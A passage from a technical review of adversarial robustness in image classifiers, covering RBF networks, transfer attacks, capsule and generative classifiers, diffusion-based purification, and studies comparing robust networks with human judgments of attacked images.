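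Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this makes RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that their confidence is low when they are wrong. They attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with the one-step method at ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

That network's robust accuracy is at most 44.6% by the usual definition, which does not depend on confidence. Low confidence helps only if the system may decline to answer, and then it will also decline some clean images. The attack was also weak because it aimed only to cause an error, while an attacker who knew about the confidence check would look for a high-confidence error.

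Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later supported part of the argument in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that an RBF network's confidence approaches an even split between the classes far from its training data. Under mild conditions, a ReLU network instead gives one class a confidence near 1 when the input moves far enough in nearly every direction. But adversarial examples lie close to real images, and the ReLU result requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

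Because the influence of stored examples fades with distance, an RBF model also has difficulty generalising. A digit shifted by a few pixels can be far from every stored example, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that RBF units perform poorly under such changes. This weakness doesn't show on an easy task. In Kantchelian and colleagues' test on the digits 2 and 6, an RBF support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples, had the same 0.25% error as a neural network. It also seemed the hardest model to fool, though gradient descent may have made little progress where the influence of stored examples had faded.

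*Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) puts RBF units only in the last layer of a deep network to avoid the accuracy problem. With a threshold for declining to answer, the network resisted several attacks and lost little accuracy. However, it measures distances between features, so it may share the weakness of the LPIPS prototypes.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers kernel machines, faster approximations to them and Recursive Feature Machines, a newer type that learns which input features matter. On images and tabular data, their accuracy fell more gradually under attack than that of neural networks. This result is about "native" robustness, meaning robustness without adversarial training. Ordinary networks have little of it, so a more gradual decline doesn't mean kernel machines are competitive with adversarially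 trained networks.

### Attacks that cross between families

When a classifier has no gradient, an attacker can also use the gradient of a different kind of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how well this works between a convolutional network, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a linear SVM, a decision tree and 1-NN, all trained on MNIST.

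The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial digits made to attack logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the most vulnerable model overall, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of adversarial digits depending on which model they were made to attack. A vote among all five models gave little protection, with up to 44.14% of adversarial digits misclassified.

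The convolutional network seemed the most resistant, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. That range includes digits altered to fool the network itself, so even the direct attack succeeded at most 38.27% of the time. The attack took a single step at ε = 0.25, and a stronger one would probably have worked better, both directly and when transferred. Attacks made on the tree are also hard to compare with the rest because they changed the images by about a tenth as much on average.

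Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically from uploaded data, without knowing what kind of model either company used. They asked each service to label 800 images, trained their own logistic regression on the labels and made adversarial digits to fool it. At ε = 0.3, these digits also fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation later showed that its model was also logistic regression, which helps explain the higher figure.

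Transfer attacks are a useful check on tree models and nearest-neighbour classifiers that are too large for an exact solver. However, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, as the k-Winners-Take-All network showed.

### From digits to photographs

The high exact scores on MNIST depend on a peculiarity of the data. More than 80% of its pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can't push such a pixel across a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. Andriushchenko and Hein found that their robust trees placed nearly all their thresholds in that range, so most of the changes an attacker could make had no effect on the trees' outputs.

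The pixel values in colour photographs span the whole range, so some will lie close to any threshold. The trees' robust accuracy fell from 87.5% on MNIST to 25.3% on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation bound for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth as large. Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data and tested it on images mostly to compare it with neural networks.

Low accuracy can be an obstacle even when exact robustness is quick to compute. Voráček and Hein computed the exact robustness radius of a nearest-prototype classifier on CIFAR-10 in less than a second per image, but the classifier got more than half of the clean images wrong. Using a network's features instead of pixels recovers much of the accuracy, but the method no longer gives the exact radius in pixels.

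Robustness scores on digits are therefore poor predictors of robustness on photographs, for trees and nearest neighbours as much as for networks. Exact methods show that a plausible attack can overestimate the smallest adversarial change, by 8% in one case and by a factor of 2.6 in another. These figures cannot be used to correct an AutoAttack score, because the attacks and classifiers are different, but they are reasons to treat an untested attack's score on photographs as provisional. The exact methods also find tiny adversarial changes in classifiers that have no convolutions, layers or gradients.

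## Capsule networks and generative classifiers

Nearest-neighbour classifiers compare an image with stored examples of each class. Generative classifiers compare it with a learned model of each class, which can also describe images that nobody stored. Most of the networks discussed so far are discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y | x), the probability of class y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of image x among images of class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

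p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the class is. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so if all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the one under which the image is most probable.

Suppose real photographs usually have a probability of around 10^−500 under their own class, and an attacked photograph has 10^−900 under "dog" and 10^−905 under "cat". The attacked photograph is 100,000 times as probable under "dog" as under "cat", and a discriminative classifier gives only that ratio. A generative classifier also gives the two probabilities, both far too low for a real photograph of either animal, so it could decline to answer. Researchers also hoped that generative classifiers would be harder to fool in the first place, because they have to account for the whole image rather than rely on a few fragile details.

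*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proved that even a nearly perfect generative model is not guaranteed to be robust. Such a model can be confidently wrong only in a region of small volume, but an attacker only needs to start near that region. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, so a great many inputs can lie close to a tiny region. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a model that matches the true distribution arbitrarily closely, yet nearly half of the inputs it classifies correctly are a small step away from an undetectable error.

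### Capsule networks

Capsule networks use part of the generative idea. Sara Sabour and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2017. It groups features into vectors called capsules. The length of a class's capsule gives the network's confidence in that class. Each low-level capsule u_i casts a vote for each class j, which is another vector:

vote for class j = W_ij u_i

The matrices W_ij are learned. Routing by agreement then sets the weight of each vote.

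1. Give every vote a starting weight.
2. For each class, add up the weighted votes and shrink the result to a length below 1.
3. Raise the weight of votes that point the same way as the result, lower the weight of votes that point against it, and return to the second step.

After a few rounds of routing, the network predicts the class with the longest vector. During training, a second network also reconstructs the image from the correct class's capsule, which trains the capsule to encode the image's appearance as well as its class.

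Two papers from 2018 and 2019 reported that capsule networks resisted white-box attacks better than comparable convolutional networks. Felix Michels and colleagues found in 2019 that this did not hold for every attack. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021), Gu, Wu and Tresp suspected that the repeated routing was masking gradients. Their attack leaves routing out of the gradient calculation. It changes the image so that the unweighted average of the votes favours a wrong class, then tests the changed image on the complete network. They compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network built on the same layers, using 40-step PGD for the adversarially trained pairs. The perturbation bound was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

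| Data and training | ResNet-18 | Capsules, direct attack | Capsules, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 17.30% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 43.91% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.06% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 36.05% | 33.40% | 30.44% |

With ordinary training, the vote attack removed most of the capsule network's apparent advantage. A small lead remained, but Gu and colleagues declined to call the network more robust, because it has more parameters and a better attack might lower its score further. After adversarial training, it had no advantage, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 75.0% compared with 79.5%.

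The redrawn image can also be used to detect attacks. A detector from 2020 flags an input if it differs too much from the image redrawn from the winning capsule, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. Gu and colleagues designed an attack that causes misclassification while keeping the redrawn image close to the input. On Fashion-MNIST, 86.1% of the attacked images were misclassified and undetected, compared with 81.2% for a convolutional network with the same kind of detector, so capsules gave no extra protection.

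Routing itself may do more harm than good. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested geometric distortions and overlapping digits, but no adversarial attacks. They found that routing could reduce robustness and that a simple convolutional network could outperform the capsule network. The thesis *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites work in which every routing method proposed until then did worse than uniform or random weights.

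### Analysis by Synthesis: ten models of ten digits

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) is a fully generative classifier for MNIST, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. It has a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) for each digit. The part of the VAE that matters here is a generator G_c, which turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a drawing of digit c. To classify an image x, ABS searches each of the ten generators for the drawing that explains x best:

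score for digit c = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty for an unusual z ]

The constant σ sets how much a mismatch counts. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. A VAE also has an encoder that estimates the code in a single pass. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training because an attacker could fool it.

This design allows a lower bound on robustness. Let d_own be the distance from the image to the best drawing of the correct digit, and d_rival the distance to the closest drawing of any other digit. A change of l2 length ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε. Leaving aside the penalty, the prediction therefore stays the same as long as

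ε < (d_rival − d_own) / 2

This matches the triangle-inequality guarantee for nearest neighbours. The bound averaged 0.690 on the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network trained to have a guarantee. The bound holds only if the search found the closest rival drawing. Schott and colleagues think the search nearly always came very close, but they have no proof.

They also ran a wide range of attacks under three norms, including l0, which counts the changed pixels. For each norm, the table gives the percentage of digits still classified correctly after all of that norm's attacks. "Rounding" means setting every pixel to black or white before classification.

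| Bound | Ordinary CNN | CNN with rounding | CNN, adversarial training | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| l0, 12 pixels | 19 | 38 | 0 | 78 | 82 |
| l2, 1.5 | 8 | 3 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 0 | 64 | 88 | 8 | 77 |

The adversarially trained CNN, by Mądry and colleagues, was trained only against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and it leads at that same bound. At 0.35, ABS with rounding would be ahead. The median change needed to fool ABS with rounding was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the CNN.

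Schott and colleagues claimed the best results under all three norms, but no single version of ABS achieved all three. Plain ABS was best under l2 but had almost no robustness under l-infinity, while the version with rounding was no better than the CNN under l2. Much of the l-infinity result probably comes from the rounding, which alone raised an ordinary CNN's accuracy under l-infinity attack from 0% to 64%.

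ABS has no usable gradient because each classification involves a search. Schott and colleagues therefore estimated gradients numerically and wrote an attack that moves the image towards the best drawing of a rival digit. They also used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the image misclassified. This attack mattered most for the adversarially trained CNN, which it fooled with a median l2 change of 1.4, compared with 4.8 for the best attack that used the network's own gradients. The 80% for ABS is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The prototype classifier of Voráček and Hein later reached an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% at a slightly larger perturbation limit of 1.58.

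### Why the approach failed on photographs

In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly. To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues studied flow models, which are generative networks that can compute an image's exact probability. Their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits to encode each colour value, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. Knowing the class can save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per image. Ignoring the class therefore has almost no effect on how well a model meets the training objective of assigning high probability to real images. The flow model trained on this objective had 56.8% accuracy, and training with extra emphasis on the label raised this to 84.0%.

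The better classifier was still easy to fool on CIFAR-10, even when Fetaya and colleagues let it reject any image to which it assigned too low a probability. They adapted the Boundary Attack to avoid rejection, and it succeeded every time within an l2 bound of 0.13, about a quarter of RobustBench's usual l2 bound. On MNIST, the attack never succeeded within a bound of 1.5.

They then blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. A good model should assign these blends low probability. On MNIST, the model accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for every pair, and on average gave the blends a slightly higher probability than real photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through an image that the model would reject.

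Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds to find out whether the digits or the backgrounds made the difference. The model classified 98% of these images correctly, but it accepted blends just as it had on CIFAR-10. The class determines most of the pixels in plain MNIST, whereas most of the pixels in a photograph of a cat depend on the pose, the lighting and the background, and nearly all of what a generative model learns is how to model those.

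### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate photographs far better than VAEs do, so they gave the generative approach a second chance. Training adds random noise n to an image, in an amount that depends on a time t, and teaches a network to predict the noise. If the network also receives a class label, its errors show how well the label fits. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned this into a classifier:

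D(y) = average over t and n of w_t ‖predicted noise given y − n‖²

p(y | x) = e^(−D(y)) / Σ_k e^(−D(k))

The weight w_t depends on the amount of noise. If D is 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", "cat" is e³ (about 20) times as probable as "dog". The formula is exact only if D differs from the image's true negative log-probability by the same amount for every class, which real models don't guarantee.

Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would have 100% robust accuracy. This is little evidence about real ones, because the ideal model compares the input with known images of each class, including those in the test set. The original photograph is then nearly always the closest match to its attacked copy.

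Their actual diffusion classifier had 35.94% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is low compared with adversarial training, but the classifier was not trained on attacked images, and three earlier generative classifiers scored between 0% and 8.20%. To improve it, they added a step called likelihood maximisation, which changes the image by up to 8/255 to make it more probable, without using a class label. They call the result the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

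The table also includes DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model only to clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it. All the scores are for the same 512 test images, and the times are for one image on one graphics processor (GPU).

| System | Clean | Robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 93.36% | 70.90% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 | 90.97% | 44.53% | 0.60 |
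| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 9.76 |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 1.43 |

RDC's lead over the adversarially trained network is about 24 images. RDC's score also depends on BPDA, which approximates the gradient by treating the likelihood-maximisation steps as if they returned the image unchanged. An exact gradient has to pass through those steps, which themselves use gradients, and Chen and colleagues had enough memory to do this for only one step, while the full system uses five. With one step, the exact attack left 69.53% accuracy and BPDA left 69.92%, so they concluded that BPDA was good enough. But the approximation could well get worse with five steps.

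Other checks support their result. Averaging ten gradients per step did not lower RDC's accuracy on 64 images. A diffusion network retrained with the ordinary classification loss had 0% robust accuracy, so the attack can work on this kind of architecture. The 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier is more reliable than RDC's score because AutoAttack can use the plain classifier's gradients directly.

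### DiffPure and the gradient through a hundred steps

Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022. It adds enough random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, each requiring a full pass through a large network. If it adds too little noise, the pattern remains, but too much may change what the image shows, such as turning a cat into a dog.

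These steps make DiffPure hard to attack even if adversarial examples exist. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every step, which together don't fit in a GPU's memory. Each run also uses fresh noise, so the attacker has to average over many runs. The BPDA shortcut that Chen and colleagues used on RDC also works badly here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA suits blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but not diffusion, which changes it considerably.

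DiffPure's developers saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs intermediate values by solving the denoising equation backwards. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors in this method weakened the attack. They replaced the method with a surrogate that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Later work, including *ADBM* (2024) and that of Chen and colleagues, computed the exact gradient by checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed. The original score in the first row is taken from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

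| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, AutoAttack | adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, BPDA | denoising ignored | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | surrogate | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, PGD | exact | 45.83% |
| Chen and colleagues, PGD | exact | 44.53% |

The last three figures come from different teams and two ways of computing the gradient, yet they differ by at most 2.4 points. DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore probably no higher than about 45%, roughly what Mądry and colleagues' network had in 2017. With the same surrogate, AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by almost 17 points compared with PGD averaged over 20 random runs, so Lee and Kim recommend averaged PGD for diffusion purifiers.

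Other purifiers did worse. Accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, another diffusion method, and from 47.18% to 0% for DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion. Lee and Kim also attacked the stable neural ODE network of Kang and colleagues, whose original evaluation had used the adjoint method too. With direct backpropagation, its accuracy was 49.28%, lower than the 53.69% of the network without the ODE block.

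Some of DiffPure's remaining robustness may come from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers in advance and concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly evade the attack and do little to remove it. No real attacker would know those numbers, so the test helps explain how the defence works but does not fairly measure its robustness. Chen and colleagues similarly observed that attacks did not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class, but traces of the attacker's pattern survived and fooled the network that classified its output.

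### Where both approaches stand in 2026

In 2026, Habibi and colleagues still compared their oscillator network with DiffPure's original score of 71.29%, obtained with a WideResNet-70-16. That score predates Lee and Kim's re-evaluation.

Newer purifiers, like Chen and colleagues' likelihood maximisation, have moved towards optimisation at test time. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine the diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels, using high noise to recover the overall shape and low noise to restore detail. They report better robust accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive attacks, but warn that an attack can severely inflate the score if it skips the optimisation loop or doesn't track gradients through it properly. RDC's 75.67% came from such an attack, and no exact-gradient evaluation of the five-step version appears to have been published.

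Even careful attacks may stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on screenshots of web shops for AI agents, attacking them with exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second one's by 2.5. On ten pages, accuracy was still 30% and 35% with a bound of 128/255, which is wide enough to turn a whole page grey. A perfect attack with that bound should reduce accuracy to chance.

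Diffusion models have been most successful when used in training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive RobustBench models rely on adversarial training, and uses diffusion models to supply both synthetic images and internal features for it. The finished classifier needs no extra compute to run. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reduces the compute needed for training by fitting a small classifier to a diffusion model's fixed features, without full adversarial training. This classifier was less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks, both on clean images and under attack.

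### The cost of a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues found that DiffPure takes about 60 times as long per image as a WideResNet-70-16, RDC about 140 times as long, and the plain diffusion classifier nearly 1,000 times as long. The plain classifier needs a separate pass for each class at each noise level, so it would need 100 times as many passes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes as for CIFAR-10's 10. RDC avoids this by using a modified network that predicts the noise for all classes at once.

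RDC and the adversarially trained WideResNet in the same table both rely on a diffusion model called EDM. The WideResNet's developers used EDM only to generate training images, whereas RDC runs a version of EDM on every image it classifies. If both classifiers were allowed the same amount of computation per image, the WideResNet's developers could use 140 times as much as they do now, perhaps on a much larger network or an ensemble.

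Attacks also take more compute. Lee and Kim's PGD takes 200 steps and averages the gradient over 20 runs at each step, so it needs 4,000 gradients per image. At 0.60 seconds per run, the forward passes alone would take 40 minutes per image with full DiffPure, or about nine months for all 10,000 test images on one GPU. This is why evaluators use 512 images and attackers look for shortcuts. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a shortcut that failed after about 2,000 GPU hours. It used a second network to imitate a purifier, but the resulting gradients were no more useful than random noise. A direct attack on 64 images then succeeded in two days on two GPUs.

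With 512 images, the standard error of a score near 75% is about 1.9 points, too large to separate RDC from the best networks of 2024. RobustBench's rules exclude RDC and DiffPure because both use randomness, and RDC also because it runs an optimisation loop, so a fair test would have to happen elsewhere. It would need to test every model on the same several thousand images, with exact gradients through all five of RDC's likelihood-maximisation steps and enough attack steps and random runs for the score to stop falling.

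## Human judgments of attacked images

Every robust accuracy so far measures how often a classifier's answers on attacked images match the labels of the original photographs. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog to most people, the benchmark still counts "dog" as an error. This scoring is fair only if changes within the bound never alter what a picture shows.

Adversarial changes to images are often visible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked which ones an attack had altered. People almost always missed changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80% of those at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand, and each photograph appeared in five versions, which probably made the task easier. However, a visible change does not necessarily alter the correct label.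 Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the labels still held, after a scaling study suggested that something was limiting the scores.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, the fitted formula for the test loss is

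L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Only better images reduce the third. The loss covers both clean and attacked images, and a straight line converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The network with the record accuracy of 73.71% has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an FID of about 1.65. For these values the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a predicted loss of 0.695 and correspond to a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The close match is partly luck, because accuracy under this PGD attack is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The third term accounts for four fifths of the predicted loss. Doubling the size of both the network and the dataset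 would take four times the computation and add only about 1.5 points of accuracy.

If N and D grow without limit, accuracy levels off at about 84% with images of this quality and at 89.8% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. This is about 700 million times the computation behind the record, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 3,000 years. By the published constants, accuracy would be 88.7% with that much computation and would never reach the human average of 90.46%, so 10^30 is better understood as the number of operations needed to get close to the plateau.

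This is a very long extrapolation. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, four billion times fewer, and no generator had an FID below 1.65. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to 86.8%. All the runs used WideResNets and one training method, so a different architecture or training method could have a different limit. The formulas did well at short range. According to them, the previous record-holder was too large for the compute used to train it, and a network less than a third of its size then beat it with the same amount of compute.

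### What people saw in the attacked images

To find out whether the images themselves contributed to the plateau, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Each chose one of the ten classes for every image and marked the answer as high or low confidence. The three people also classified the clean versions afterwards.

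On average, people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also got right the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the predicted plateau, and attribute both figures to images that no longer fit their labels. The match could be a coincidence, since another reasonable formula moves the plateau by three points.

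The often-quoted 10% is this average human error, and the attack caused only part of it. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they must have misclassified between 11% and 15% of the clean ones, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a proportion. Those errors account for three or four of the ten points. Many of these images are hard to classify at 32 by 32 pixels, and the network misclassified about 632 of them before any attack.

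Bartoldson and colleagues also judged each image individually, calling it valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and in the rest they could see no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

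Three people who know what a study is looking for are a weak basis for estimating precisely how many such images there are, but there is better evidence that they exist. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images that an attack had changed by at most 8/255. Most of the audience saw a road in the image that originally showed a house, and a mountain in the one that originally showed the sea. However, the demonstration used only two selected images and a short list of possible answers, and Fort was defending his own classifier, the multi-resolution ensemble discussed earlier.

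A score of 100% would therefore require a classifier to answer "horse" for some pictures in which people see a dog. A program could do this, for example by storing the test photographs and finding the closest one, but that would be undesirable. If the study's estimates are roughly right, a network that classified these images as people do would score between 90% and 93%, and the record network's score is about four fifths of that.

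That range isn't a fixed ceiling for the leaderboard, because the invalid images came from attacks on one network. An attack on another network would invalidate different images, so deleting the same 727 for every entrant would be unfair. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack used the network's gradients and people only saw the results. An attacker who could compute gradients for a person's visual system might fool people far more often.

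### Ignoring a change that matters

If the true class changes and the classifier's answer doesn't, the classifier is wrong, but the benchmark counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this failure. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

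1. The change is within the bound, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. The classifier's answer stays the same, so f(x + δ) = f(x).
3. People give x + δ a different label from x.

The norm of a change to an image doesn't rank changes as people do. Suppose the smallest change that makes people see a particular 3 as a 5 has size 0.35, while a harmless change in shading has size 0.4. A network that resists all changes up to ε = 0.3 may still misclassify the shaded 3, but one that resists all changes up to ε = 0.4 will certainly call the new 5 a 3. No choice of ε avoids both errors. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an l2 change of 19, the same size as random noise that is hard to see.

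A better measure of distance between images would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying images perfectly. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake.

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the perturbation bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on the same new label.

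| l-infinity bound | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% succeeded | 26% succeeded |
| 0.4 | 37% succeeded | 88% succeeded |

The next table covers only the few dozen digits that people labeled differently after the attack. It shows the share of these on which each classifier agreed with the new label.

| Classifier | Bound 0.3 | Bound 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
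| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounding | 0% | 8% |

ABS with rounding had 60% robust accuracy at a bound of 0.4, yet it disagreed with people on 92% of these digits. The ordinary network, which has almost no robustness by the usual measure, agreed with people most often. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against attacks of different sizes, agreement with people fell as the training bound rose.

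Even a certified network can disagree with people about altered images. One network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered by program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even when the alteration changes what people see the digit as.

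A network can learn this much stability without losing clean accuracy because MNIST digits are so uniform. For instance, a large number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and remains one after changes of 0.4, but a digit with many bright pixels isn't necessarily an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the network agree with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network did.

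MNIST is an extreme case because its bounds are so large. Tramèr and colleagues expected the conflict to reach photographs once networks became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggests that this is beginning to happen, since some attacked images fooled both the record CIFAR-10 network and people. Training the network to score higher on those images would teach it to keep its original answer where people change theirs.

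A network's prediction can also stay the same under changes much larger than the bound allows. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved an ImageNet photograph step by step towards one of another class, removing from each step the part that would lower the network's confidence in the original class. A ResNet-50 still classified a picture as a goose with high confidence when it looked like a Scottish terrier. Whether adversarial training makes this worse depends on the measure and the network. Across blends of an original photograph and two pictures altered this way, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept an average confidence of 0.83 in the original class, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary one. But the altered pictures for the adversarially trained network looked less like their targets, and for a DeiT-S transformer,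 adversarial training lowered the average confidence from 0.68 to 0.59.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images until they looked like coloured noise, without changing the network's classification. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent this. The direct evidence that people could no longer recognise the images comes from only five participants.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

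Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet networks with people on images made to expose differences. They took two at a time of the four networks they had tested under AutoAttack, and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum is small only if the first network is confident of a lion and the second is confident of a race car. Using a generator kept the pictures object-like, whereas earlier searches over raw pixels had often produced images that people couldn't recognise.

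The experiment used 1,008 images, the three most divisive for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgments. For each image, they chose between the two classes and rated their confidence.

Each network's answers matched people's choices about half the time on images made so that it and another network would disagree. The rates were 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks matched their answer 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

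These figures depend heavily on how the images were chosen, so they don't measure how often robust networks and people disagree in general. The two networks compared on each image always give opposite answers, so exactly one agrees with whichever class a person picks, and the average for the four networks had to be 50%. If all four agreed with people on 99% of ordinary photographs but made different mistakes on the rest, a search for disagreements would find those mistakes, and each network could still score 50%.

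None of the four networks matches people's judgments much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. No network stood out in this way in the real data, and each made confident errors that people did not share.

Images made to make two networks disagree are a milder test of the other two networks, which agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people.

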